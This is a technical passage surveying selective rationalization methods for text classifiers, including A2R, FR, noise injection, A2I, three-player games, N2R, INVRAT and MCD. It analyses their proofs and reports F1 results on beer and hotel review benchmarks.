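The selector would have to keep the good span in more than half of the reviews before accuracy rose above its starting value. Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it does not cross such a dip in accuracy.

The 2021 paper proves a general version of this. Write $L(\pi, \theta)$ for the expected loss when the selector follows the policy $\pi$ (its probabilities for each mask) and the predictor has the weights $\theta$. Let $L^*(\pi)$ be the loss once the predictor has fully adapted to $\pi$. Now mix two policies, using the first with probability β and the second otherwise, and call the best predictor for the mixture $\theta_{mix}$:

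$$L^*(\beta\pi_1 + (1-\beta)\pi_2) = \beta L(\pi_1, \theta_{mix}) + (1-\beta) L(\pi_2, \theta_{mix}) \ge \beta L^*(\pi_1) + (1-\beta) L^*(\pi_2)$$

The equality holds because the expected loss is an average over masks. The inequality holds because a predictor shared by both policies cannot have a lower loss on either one than a predictor optimized for that policy alone. The adapted loss is therefore *concave*, meaning that between any two policies it never falls below the straight line joining them. Its low points are at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice, and one of these can be a poor selection.

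However, concavity makes a trap possible but does not guarantee one, since a straight line is also concave. A predictor that could use both spans equally well would reach $0.9s + 0.7(1-s)$, which rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.9, so the selector would move away from the poor span immediately. A trap requires a predictor that handles the good span badly, either because its capacity is limited or because it has rarely been trained on that span. The theorem assumes a fully adapted predictor, so it does not cover the second cause, which is probably more common with large networks.

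### A second predictor with soft attention

With soft attention, the predictor receives every sentence, weighted between 0 and 1, so it is trained partly on the good sentence even while the poor one has the larger weight. The paper proves that the adapted loss is then *convex*, with no separate low points, if certain conditions hold. For any fixed predictor, the loss must curve upwards strongly enough as the weights change. When a predictor fitted to one set of weights receives another set, its loss must also rise by only a limited amount, and the curvature must outweigh that rise.

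A further proof covers a predictor that extracts all the information in its input, provided that no two word vectors point in the same direction. Scaling a vector changes its length but not its direction, so this predictor could identify a word at 1 per cent strength as easily as one at full strength. The loss is convex here, so it has no separate low points, but it is flat wherever every word has some weight, so there is no slope towards the good sentence.

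The paper's remedy, *A2R* (attention-to-rationale), uses soft attention during training and hard selection afterwards. The selector outputs one set of weights. A hard predictor receives only the highest-weighted part of the text, while a soft predictor receives the full text, weighted. Their losses are

$$\text{hard predictor: } L_{hard} + \lambda\, JS \qquad\qquad \text{selector and soft predictor: } L_{soft} + \lambda\, JS$$

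The Jensen–Shannon divergence $JS$ measures how much the outputs of the two predictors differ. The hard predictor affects the selector's training only through $JS$, which discourages weights that work in soft form but fail when the system cuts the text. The soft predictor is discarded after training, so the exclusion guarantee holds for the system in use.

A test of the method deliberately misled the predictor by first training it only on the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. The whole system was then trained to explain ratings for aroma or palate. The human-marked text lies in the opening sentence in at most 0.5 per cent of the test reviews. The table shows each system's overlap with the human marks (F1) and how often it selected the opening sentence.

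| Aspect | Passes of pretraining | 2016 design, F1 | A2R, F1 | 2016 design, opening sentence | A2R, opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Aroma | 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Palate | 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9% | 27.5% |
| Palate | 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 83.1% | 58.0% |
| Palate | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 97.0% |

A2R escapes most of the traps but not the deepest one. The researchers repeated that case with λ set to zero, so the selector trained on soft attention alone. In theory this version should not interlock, yet it still chose the opening sentence 97.3 per cent of the time. They suspect that the pretrained predictor had become so saturated that it passed back almost no gradient, in which case a better-shaped loss would not help.

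Without a deliberate trap, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 for appearance. The course of training is consistent with interlocking. For aroma and palate, the 2016 design selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20 per cent of reviews during the first seven passes through the data. The researchers found no such pattern for appearance.

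### Learning to read punctuation

The poor span in the example above is still weak evidence for the label. In *degeneration*, a more extreme case, the selected text has nothing to do with the label, as with the lone hyphen from the aroma review. An untrained selector chooses more or less at random, and by chance it may keep a hyphen slightly more often from negative reviews. The predictor then learns to associate hyphens with negative labels. Keeping hyphens from negative reviews now lowers the loss, so the selector does it more often, which makes the hyphen a better clue.

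A hyphen, unlike the poor span, can become a nearly perfect clue to the label, because the selector has access to the whole review when it decides whether to keep one. Switching to real evidence would then not reduce the prediction loss.

Liu and colleagues deliberately caused this when they tested FR, their 2022 remedy. They pretrained a selector to keep the first word of a review if the palate rating was positive and to drop it otherwise, then trained it jointly with a fresh predictor. When the pretrained selector followed this rule for 63 per cent of reviews, the 2016 design ended with an F1 of 43.9. At 75.5 per cent, F1 fell to 8.8, while accuracy was 87.6 per cent, the highest of the design's four runs.

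The collapse in F1 is a more reliable finding than the 87.6 per cent accuracy. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports 785 positive reviews and 20 negative ones in the annotated palate set. If the accuracy was measured on that set, a model that always answered "positive" would score 97.5 per cent.

### A shared encoder and a slower predictor

In an ordinary extractor, the selector and predictor each have their own encoder, the large network that turns words into context-dependent vectors. In folded rationalization (FR), they share one. The encoder first processes the full review, and a small layer on top turns each word's vector into a selection probability. The same encoder then processes only the selected words, and another small layer predicts the label. An encoder specialized in hyphens would process full reviews poorly, so sharing the encoder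 with the selector limits how far it can adapt to such trivial features.

Liu and colleagues also give a proof, in which a word counts as uninformative if adding it to any part of the review leaves the label probabilities unchanged. They argue that once the system has reached its optimum, inserting such a word should not change which other words the selector keeps. The encoder must therefore ignore it. The predictor then cannot distinguish between two rationales made up entirely of uninformative words, so it cannot associate a hyphen with one label and a full stop with the other.

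The proof has two weaknesses. First, it assumes the system is already at its optimum, but degeneration is a failure to reach that optimum. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns idealized models. Second, it infers from equal selections that the encoder's vectors are equal, but the selection layer reduces each vector to a single number, and many different vectors give the same number.

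The experiments provide better support. When the selector had learned the first-word rule to 75.6 per cent, FR reached an F1 of 51.0. After 20 passes of pretraining on opening sentences, FR scored 70.6 for aroma and 52.9 for palate, compared with 46.3 and 0.6 for A2R. These margins are not exact, because FR selects single words and the A2R figures come from selecting whole sentences. The next table gives F1 in ordinary training, with word-level selection for all three systems.

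| Dataset | 2016 design | A2R, rebuilt | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.3 | 72.5 | 82.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 58.1 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
| Beer, palate | 65.5 | 57.4 | 67.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 43.1 | 57.1 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 33.3 | 38.7 |

FR performs best on all six datasets, while A2R performs worse than the 2016 design on two of them. A2R's advantage may therefore depend on selecting whole sentences, although a competitor's reimplementation may not perform as well as the original. FR still sometimes selects meaningful words about the wrong subject. For example, it selected text about the breakfast and the friendly staff to explain a positive rating for cleanliness.

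Sharing an encoder also forces both models to learn at the same speed. In the 2016 design, the predictor learns faster than the selector, so it can adapt to poor selections before the selector has tried many others. Liu and colleagues varied the *learning rates*, which set the size of each update, and got the best rationales when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's. They considered separate rates cumbersome to tune, especially in systems with more than two parts.

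A year later, *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates: A Flexible Lipschitz Restraint* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless introduced a method, DR, based on unequal learning rates. A *Lipschitz constant* is a limit on how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. If the constant is 2 and the vectors of two rationales are 0.1 apart, the outputs can differ by at most 0.2. A predictor with a low constant can't make opposite predictions from two rationales that differ only by a hyphen. Smaller updates to the predictor also restrain how sharply its output changes, but they don't set a fixed limit.

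### Noise in the rationale

A different way to break the loop is to make trivial words unreliable. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, replace some of the selected words with random ones before the predictor receives them. They do this only in training. The chance of replacement depends on a word's TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. For word $i$ of a document with $n$ words, it is

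$$p_i = p\,n\,\frac{w_{max} - w_i}{\sum_j (w_{max} - w_j)}$$

where $w_i$ is the word's score and $w_{max}$ the highest score in the document. The average over the document is $p$, which the researchers set between 0.05 and 0.3. The most distinctive word always stays, while common words and punctuation marks are replaced most often. The random substitutes are mostly generic words too, so that they don't introduce false evidence.

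Suppose the selector marks every negative review with a hyphen and every positive one with a full stop, and the predictor reads this code perfectly. If the noise replaces the mark in 20 per cent of cases, the predictor has to guess in those cases, and accuracy falls to 90 per cent. The noise almost never replaces a rare word like "stale", which gives real evidence an advantage over the code. But if the selector uses three hyphens, the noise replaces all three in only 0.8 per cent of cases, and accuracy returns to 99.6 per cent. Trivial codes therefore need more tokens to stay accurate under noise, but they are still possible.

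Storek and colleagues added noise to a version of A2R that uses BERT as its selector. BeerAdvocate had asked for its reviews to be withdrawn, so they assembled a new benchmark of 40,000 unmarked film reviews for training and 2,000 marked ones for testing. They averaged their results over five runs.

| Task | Overlap F1, no noise | Overlap F1, noise | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
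| New film benchmark, BERT's weights fixed | 30.0 | 30.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| New film benchmark, BERT's weights trained | 27.6 | 33.3 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Film reviews from ERASER | 36.4 | 38.6 | 84.0 | 85.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 19.3 | 23.8 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 36.7 | 39.5 | 82.1 | 78.2 |

The first two rows are the most informative. Without noise, training BERT's weights made the rationales worse than leaving them fixed, although a trainable selector can represent everything a fixed one can. With noise, the trainable selector was clearly better. We would expect this if a stronger selector is also better at exploiting the predictor's quirks.

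The method lowered accuracy on FEVER by almost four points. The best noise level ranged from 0.05 on FEVER to 0.3 on MultiRC, so it must be tuned for each task. Storek and colleagues also noticed that the selector sometimes skipped "film" in phrases where annotators had marked it, because training with noise had led it to avoid common words.

### Correlations that the selector creates

Irrelevant text in a dataset can correlate with the label, for example because beers that smell good also tend to look good. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can create such correlations even in data that have none.

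Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each with at least one full stop and one comma. Because every review has a full stop, its presence doesn't help predict the label. The selector must keep exactly one punctuation mark from each review.

| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contain a full stop | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Untrained selector keeps the full stop | 55 | 45 | 55% |
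| Untrained selector keeps the comma | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| Later in training, selector keeps the full stop | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Later in training, selector keeps the comma | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A selector that tossed a coin for each review would produce a gap at least as large as the initial one in about one in six runs. The predictor can learn this small difference, and joint training then widens it. To reach the 90 per cent stage, the selector has to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones by itself.

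A pattern $T$ can be independent of the label $Y$ in the data, so that $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$, but become dependent on it once a selector $g$ chooses the samples, so that $P(Y \mid T, g) \ne P(Y)$. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work treated the selected samples as if they came straight from the data. The argument that joint training maximizes mutual information with the label rests on the same assumption. A full stop can have high mutual information with the rating in the selected samples even though it has none in the dataset.

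Liu and colleagues ran an experiment on aroma reviews in which they trained the selector only on the penalties for length and scattering, so it picked about 10 per cent of each text without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data, but a predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58 per cent on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contain little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned trivial patterns.

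The first predictor also did poorly on validation data. They attribute this to overfitting on trivial patterns, but memorization explains it at least as well. The training set has 30,338 reviews of about 144 words each, so a typical fragment has 14 words and hardly any two are alike. A network can memorize the label of each fragment without learning any rule. With the selector's code in the table above, the predictor would still score well on validation data, because the same selector would keep full stops from the positive reviews there too. The poor validation results therefore count against a stable code in this experiment.

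The 58 per cent may also underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, because a predictor trained on full reviews was not trained on text that is nine-tenths gaps. Still, the experiment shows that a predictor can reach high training accuracy on nearly worthless text. A selector that relies on the predictor's training loss can therefore get a good score for a bad selection.

### Training against an attacker

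The remedy in the same paper, *A2I* (attack to inspection and instruction), adds a second selector, the attacker, which learns to pick words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and flip the prediction. If the predictor relies on "lovely amber colour", reviews that criticize the beer's appearance will rarely contain anything similar for the attacker to pick.

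The two steps below alternate, for a task with two labels:

1. The attacker trains to make the predictor output the wrong label, while the predictor stays fixed.
2. The selector and predictor train as usual, and the predictor also trains to output 50 per cent for each label on the attacker's words.

The attacker has a length penalty but none for scattered words, because trivial patterns are often scattered.

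Real evidence can also occur in reviews with the opposite label, and the second step might then teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. If the selector finds a positive phrase in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and the attacker finds it in a share $P_2$ of negative ones, the predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2P_1 + 2P_2}$$

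With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.9. It stays at or above 0.75 as long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so real evidence keeps its meaning.

The same formula also applies to trivial selections such as a full stop. Every review contains one, so both shares can be 1, and the predictor's confidence would settle at 0.75 instead of the intended 0.5. By this calculation, the instruction makes a full stop less useful to select than real evidence, but still somewhat useful.

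In practice, training seems to have gone further. Liu and colleagues measured the *attack success rate*, the share of reviews in which the attacker's words flip the label. It was very high against the 2016 design and close to 50 per cent with A2I, which is what one would expect from a predictor trained to be undecided about the attacker's words. If that predictor had still given full stops a confidence of 0.75, the attacker would have succeeded almost every time. However, both rates include attacks that use more than trivia such as full stops. Many reviews praise a beer's look and criticize its taste, so an attacker can succeed with a real opinion about the wrong aspect. Liu and colleagues welcome this because it teaches the predictor to ignore the other aspects.

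The overlap with human marks is more independent evidence. The table gives F1 scores with about 10 per cent of the text selected.

| Dataset | 2016 design | With A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
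| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

A2I also helped on beer reviews when the systems selected 20 or 30 per cent of the text, bringing the total to 24 improvements in 24 comparisons. But all the text experiments used a single random seed, and extractors can vary widely between runs. The smaller gains could easily be chance, though it is harder for chance to explain why every comparison favoured A2I. On two sets of artificial graphs, where Liu and colleagues averaged over five seeds, A2I raised the 2016 design's F1 from 36.4 to 40.0 and from 43.2 to 44.6, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 3.8 points.

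FR's advantage over the 2016 design is less consistent in these experiments than in FR's own paper. With 20 per cent of the text selected, FR led by 8 points for appearance and nearly 20 for aroma but trailed by 7 for palate. The choice of encoder mattered even more. With BERT in place of a small recurrent network, FR with A2I scored only 33.6 for appearance, 40.5 for aroma and 33.3 for palate. These scores were still better than those of FR alone but far below those with the recurrent network.

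## Missed evidence and correlations in the data

Interlocking and degeneration come from how the selector and predictor adapt to each other. Two other faults come from the training objective, so they can remain even if training reaches the lowest possible loss. The selected text may contain only part of the evidence, or it may predict the label without being a reason for it.

### Why part of the evidence is enough

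Liu and colleagues illustrate the first fault with a comment about food: "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either clause is enough to show that the comment is positive. If $R_1$ is the first clause, $R_2$ the second and $Y$ the label, the information that the second clause adds to the first is

$$I(Y;R_2 \mid R_1) = I(Y;R_1,R_2) - I(Y;R_1)$$

When the first clause removes all doubt about the label, the two terms on the right are equal and the second clause adds nothing. If instead half of all comments are positive and each clause matches the label 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, one clause provides 0.53 bits of information about the label and both together provide 0.74. The second clause adds 0.21 bits, about 40 per cent of what it provides alone.

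The added information is smaller than $I(Y;R_2)$ whenever the two clauses together carry less than the sum of what they carry separately. An equivalent condition is

$$I(R_1;R_2) > I(R_1;R_2 \mid Y)$$

which means that the clauses predict each other better when the label is unknown than when it is known. Two statements of the same opinion usually meet this condition, since the opinion is most of what they have in common. The reverse also happens. If "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are equally common, the adjective alone carries no information about the label and neither does the presence of "not", but together they determine it.

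The sigmoid at the predictor's output adds to the problem. Suppose each clause raises the logit for "positive" by 4. The first clause lowers the cross-entropy from 0.693 to 0.018, and the second lowers it to 0.0003. A length penalty will easily outweigh the gain from the second clause. A target share doesn't help much either, because filling the quota with irrelevant words instead of the second clause raises the cross-entropy by at most 0.018.

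Liu and colleagues took the words that people had marked as evidence about aroma in beer reviews, replaced some of them with random words from the same review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. Once more than about 60 per cent of the words were real evidence, accuracy and loss improved only slowly as the rest were added.

An extractor can predict labels accurately while missing much of the evidence, as the hotel reviews show. For cleanliness, the standard extractor (the 2016 design) predicted 97.2 per cent of labels correctly on data with about as many negative reviews as positive ones. Its rationales had an F1 of 35.6 and contained less than half of the marked words. The selections were longer than the marked passages, which would have limited F1 to about 74 even if they had included every marked word, so length was not the main reason for the low score.

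### An adversary that receives the discarded words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, the *complement predictor*, which receives only the words that the selector has dropped and learns to predict the label from them. The selector trains to make the ordinary predictor succeed and the complement predictor fail. Apart from the penalties for length and switches, its loss is

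$$L_{kept} + \lambda \max(L_{kept} - L_{dropped} + h,\ 0)$$

where $L_{kept}$ and $L_{dropped}$ are the losses of the two predictors and $h$ is a margin that the researchers set. Take the food comment with a margin of 0.5. If the selector keeps only the first clause, both predictors have a loss of 0.018 and the second term is 0.5λ. If it keeps both clauses, the complement predictor can only guess, its loss rises to 0.69, and the second term drops to zero. The second clause is now worth selecting even though it hardly improves the prediction. The same term discourages a selector from keeping a lone hyphen, since that would leave all the real evidence to the adversary.

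The paper proves that a rationale minimizes the selector's loss if it is sufficient, comprehensive and brief. The proof assumes the best possible predictors, and it does not apply when the evidence is longer than the length limit, because no selection can then meet all three conditions.

A second change in the same paper is the *introspective selector*. An ordinary classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector then receives both the text and the predicted label. The researchers introduced it because a selector given only the text has to find evidence without any indication of which label the evidence should support.

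They tested both changes on ratings of beer appearance. The first three columns of figures come from full reviews. The last two come from a harder dataset that contains only the sentences about appearance, from which each system kept about eight words. All figures are percentages.

| System | Accuracy, 10% kept | Precision, 10% kept | Recall, 20% kept | Accuracy from kept words | Accuracy from dropped words |
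|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| With adversary | 83.5 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 87.1 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective with adversary | 86.2 | 85.7 | 79.4 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The adversary raised the recall of the 2016 design by five points, as hoped, but the complement predictor still did much better than chance. It predicted the right label from the dropped words 73.2 per cent of the time, against about 50 for guessing. The adversary had lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points. On the AskUbuntu questions, ranking similar questions by the dropped words worked almost as well as ranking them by the kept words (a MAP of 46.1 against 48.6).

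Two evaluators read only the text outside the rationale. They said they could not tell the sentiment in 54.0 per cent of cases for the introspective system with the adversary, compared with 43.5 per cent for the 2016 design.

The introspective selector without an adversary matched the accuracy of a classifier on the full text, but its rationales were much worse. The selector already has the predicted label, so it only needs to choose words that signal that label to the predictor. The paper acknowledges that introspection makes degeneration more severe, and the last column confirms this by showing that nearly all the evidence stayed outside the rationale.

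Adding the adversary fixed the word selection, but the classifier still predicts the label from the full text before the selector picks any words. If the classifier relied on "Excellent aroma" to predict a good appearance rating, the selector could still pick "light tan head" to support that label. The rationale would be faithful to the predictor but would not show what the classifier relied on.

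### Rewarding a large response instead of a low loss

Liu and colleagues remove the prediction loss from the selector's training altogether. Their method, *N2R* (norm to rationale), rewards the selector for words that produce a long vector in the predictor's encoder. The length of a vector is its *norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two models train in turn:

$$\text{selector: } \min\ -\log \lVert \text{Enc}(Z) \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{predictor: } \min\ \text{cross-entropy}(Y, \text{prediction from } Z)$$

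Here $\text{Enc}(Z)$ is the encoder's final vector for the rationale $Z$. The predictor's weights stay fixed while the selector learns, so the system can't satisfy the first objective by enlarging the encoder's weights.

The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and each number in the output measures how well the input lines up with one column of that matrix. In trained networks, the columns tend to point in only a few directions, which depend on what the network has learned. Liu and colleagues argue that text the network can use lines up with these directions and produces an output with a large norm, while other text behaves like noise and produces one with a norm near zero.

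The argument partly relies on random vectors in many dimensions being almost at right angles to each other, but this alone doesn't bring the output norm for unfamiliar text close to zero. In 100 dimensions, a random input of length 1 has a typical dot product of about 0.1 with a column of length 1. Over 100 columns, the squares of these products add up to about 1, so the output is about as long as the input. Familiar inputs stand out only if the columns are concentrated in fewer dimensions. For example, if the columns are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional subspace, an input within that subspace produces a norm of about 3.2, while a random input still produces about 1.

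A large norm also doesn't prove that the predictor uses the text, because the norm measures how strongly the encoder responds, and the next layer may ignore that response. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers and the final layer uses only the first. N2R would select a phrase with the vector (0, 3), which has a norm of 3 but no effect on the prediction, over a phrase with the vector (1, 0), which affects the prediction but has a norm of only 1.

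Liu and colleagues also derive that the norm should grow in proportion to the share of real evidence. The derivation covers one linear layer and assumes that every useful dimension contributes equally, which they concede "may not hold in reality". Their experiment with replaced words gives better support, because the norm kept rising on all four text datasets as the share of marked words approached 100 per cent. This shows that the norm tracks what people mark, but to test whether the model uses those words, one would have to check whether the part of the vector that makes it long also changes the prediction.

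The table gives F1 scores for about 15 per cent of the text, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is for a selector trained on both objectives.

| Dataset | Standard extractor | N2R | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 (2.1) | 72.7 (2.1) | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 (10.4) | 68.7 (1.1) | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 (1.4) | 48.6 (0.6) | 49.5 |
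| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 (0.8) | 39.8 (0.6) | 40.4 |

The gains for appearance and cleanliness are clearly larger than the variation between runs. For aroma, the standard extractor's results varied so much that the 2.9-point difference is not strong evidence of a better average, though N2R was far more consistent. Combining the objectives worked best on every dataset. Liu and colleagues explain that cross-entropy gives a strong gradient early in training, when the rationale is still mostly noise, and the norm gives one later, when the rationale is mostly evidence.

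### Text that predicts the label for the wrong reason

Even a complete rationale may contain text that merely correlates with the label. The adversary in the three-player game can make this worse, since it also uses any accidental clue in the text the selector leaves out. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example from a task about the relation between two marked words, in this case "software" and "company". Its system selected "working for a software company" and "loans", which came from a later part of the sentence about paying off college debt. The paper suggests that such words correlate with the label in the dataset.

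The correlation need not be weaker than the real evidence. Chang and colleagues describe a beer review with separate passages on smell, palate and the overall impression, all of which predict the rating for smell. In their numerical example, each passage is either positive or negative:

- The smell passage determines the rating, which agrees with it 90 per cent of the time.
- The overall verdict depends on the rating and agrees with it 90 per cent of the time.
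- The palate passage agrees with the other two passages when they agree with each other, and is otherwise positive or negative with equal probability.

All three passages predict the rating with a calculated accuracy of exactly 90 per cent, so maximizing mutual information does not favor the smell passage over the other two. If the other two were slightly more accurate, a perfectly optimized selector would choose one of them.

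More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because the three passages would stay equally accurate. Any remedy needs a further assumption or further information. (These correlations are already in the data, unlike the ones that a selector creates by its own choices.)

### Agreement across environments

Chang and colleagues use *environments*, groups of examples that differ in how common certain features are. Brands of beer could serve as environments, since some are better in appearance and others in palate. The central assumption is that the real evidence has the same relation to the label in every environment, while that of other text varies.

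In the numerical example, suppose the smell passage is positive in 60 per cent of reviews in a second environment, instead of 50. The rating still agrees with the smell passage 90 per cent of the time, but a positive overall verdict now goes with a positive rating 92.6 per cent of the time, and a negative verdict with a negative rating 86.7 per cent of the time. This small shift is enough to distinguish the two passages.

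The method, *invariant rationalization* (INVRAT), trains two predictors on the same rationale. One receives only the rationale, and the other also receives the environment $E$. If the rationale contains only real evidence, knowing the environment shouldn't help, which gives the condition

$$H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z)$$

The selector therefore minimizes the first predictor's loss plus a penalty on the gap between the two predictors' losses. Suppose the rationale is a comma that matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 70 per cent in another. A predictor that receives the environment as input has an average loss of 0.675 bits, and one that doesn't has 0.722. The gap is only 0.047 bits, so the penalty needs a large weight to affect the selection.

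Chang and colleagues tested this with film reviews by adding a comma or full stop that correlated with the label. The correlation was strong in both training environments, though stronger in one, and was reversed in the test data. The 2016 design selected the added punctuation in 78.2 per cent of test reviews and reached 72.3 per cent accuracy. INVRAT never selected it and reached 87.1 per cent.

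For beer, they deliberately trained on reviews whose ratings for different aspects are strongly correlated, and split them into two environments by how strong the correlation was. The table gives F1 scores for 20-word rationales.

| System | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| Three-player game | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| INVRAT | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

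On appearance, the three-player game had the highest validation accuracy of the three systems, 82.6 per cent against 81.3 for INVRAT, but its rationales were mostly about something else. INVRAT's advantage was smaller at other rationale lengths. With ten-word rationales, it matched the three-player game on aroma.

INVRAT can remove only correlations that change between the environments it is given. If beers with a good smell had an equally good palate in every brand, and the ratings followed the palate text in the same way everywhere, INVRAT would have no change to detect. It can also reject real evidence if that evidence relates to the rating differently across environments. For example, if reviewers gave a 4 for a thin head on a cheap lager and a 3 for the same head on an expensive ale, INVRAT would reject the description of the head.

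### Independence from the discarded text

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, object that environments require prior knowledge of the correlations to be removed. Their criterion, *minimum conditional dependence* (MCD), uses only texts and labels. It rests on *d-separation*, a rule for reading independence from a diagram of causes. In their example, a reputable brand tends to produce both a good taste and a good smell, and only the text about smell affects the smell rating:

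$$\text{taste text} \leftarrow \text{brand} \rightarrow \text{smell text} \rightarrow \text{smell rating}$$

If each arrow holds 90 per cent of the time, a positive taste passage goes with a positive smell passage in 82 per cent of reviews and with a positive smell rating in 75.6 per cent. But once the smell passage is known, the taste passage doesn't help predict the rating, because the only path between them runs through the smell passage. MCD therefore requires the discarded text to be independent of the label once the rationale is known. The MCD paper proves that such a rationale must include every direct cause of the label. The rationale can also include extra text, which the length penalty has to remove.

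They measure the remaining dependence with the KL divergence between the label probabilities given the full text and those given the rationale. With ideal predictors, the average of this divergence is

$$I(Y;X \mid Z) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z)$$

where $X$ is the full text. The dataset fixes the first term on the right, so minimizing the dependence is the same as maximizing the mutual information between rationale and label. In the brand example, the older criterion would also choose the smell passage, which is right 90 per cent of the time, over the taste passage. MCD's ideal solution is therefore no different, and any advantage must come from how training reaches it with imperfect predictors. This fits the paper's own description of the correlations as a source of local optima.

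MCD also needs a diagram in which no part of the text is an effect of the label. In the example from Chang and colleagues, a positive smell passage makes a positive rating 90 per cent likely, and a positive overall verdict raises this to 98.8 per cent. The verdict is informative even given the smell passage, so MCD would have to select it too.

BeerAdvocate reviewers tasted the beer, then wrote the text and gave the ratings, so the text does not literally cause the rating. The brand example instead assumes that annotators assign the smell rating after reading the text. In this research, "causal" text mostly means text about the aspect being rated, which is also what human annotators marked.

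MCD improved F1 by up to 13.7 per cent over the best earlier methods. The method needs no additional data, so the improvement is useful even though the theory does not fully explain it.

### Words that change the outcome

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, also use no environments. They score each selected word on whether it is both sufficient and necessary for the label. The score is the probability that the label would be right with the word in the rationale and wrong without it, while all other selections stay the same. A rationale's score is the geometric mean over its words, and training adds a lower bound on this score to the usual objective.

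No dataset records what the label would have been under a different selection, so the method needs three assumptions. *Consistency* means that the observed label is the one the observed selection produces. *Ignorability* means that, once the text is known, no hidden factor influences both the selection and the label. *Monotonicity* means that keeping a selected word never turns a right label into a wrong one. Monotonicity fails if a word of praise in a mostly negative review misleads the predictor.

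Under these assumptions, a word's score is the difference in the correct label's probability with and without the word. If that probability is 0.9 with "stale" and 0.3 without it, "stale" scores 0.6. A palate phrase that adds nothing once the aroma phrase is there scores zero, even if it could predict the rating on its own. In a simulation with two real features and a third that was a noisy copy of one of them, the two real features predicted as well as all three, but only the causal score favoured the pair.

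The score has the opposite effect on missed evidence. If a rationale contains both clauses of the food comment, removing either one leaves the label unchanged, so both clauses score zero and so does the rationale. Dropping one clause raises the score of the other, so the method rewards the kind of omission that the three-player game penalizes. Zhang and colleagues count this as "efficiency", which is fair if the goal is the shortest sufficient explanation, but it doesn't suit a reader who wants all the evidence.

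Their experiments used BERT and kept 10 per cent of each beer review. Their method's F1 was 39.0 for appearance and 49.1 for aroma, compared with 36.7 and 33.2 for INVRAT and 25.2 and 32.0 for the 2016 design. N2R later reached 49.9 and 57.6 in the same setting without any causal criterion. The older scores in that comparison were copied from Zhang and colleagues, not rerun, so the size of N2R's lead is uncertain. The result still suggests that much of the overlap with human marks depends on how well training works, not on whether the objective is causal.

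### Shortcuts that people did not mark

*Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses human marks to find the correlations. Its method, SSR, requires marks for a quarter of the training texts.

1. An ordinary extractor trains on labels alone.
2. It selects rationales for the marked texts. Any run of three or more words that it selects and people did not mark counts as a *shortcut*.
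3. The predictor learns to give every label the same probability when it receives only a shortcut.
4. The system also trains on the unmarked texts with the same weights, so that what it learned about shortcuts carries over.

A second version trains a network to estimate how the encoder would represent the shortcuts in unmarked texts. Yue and colleagues also create extra training texts by replacing the shortcuts with other words.

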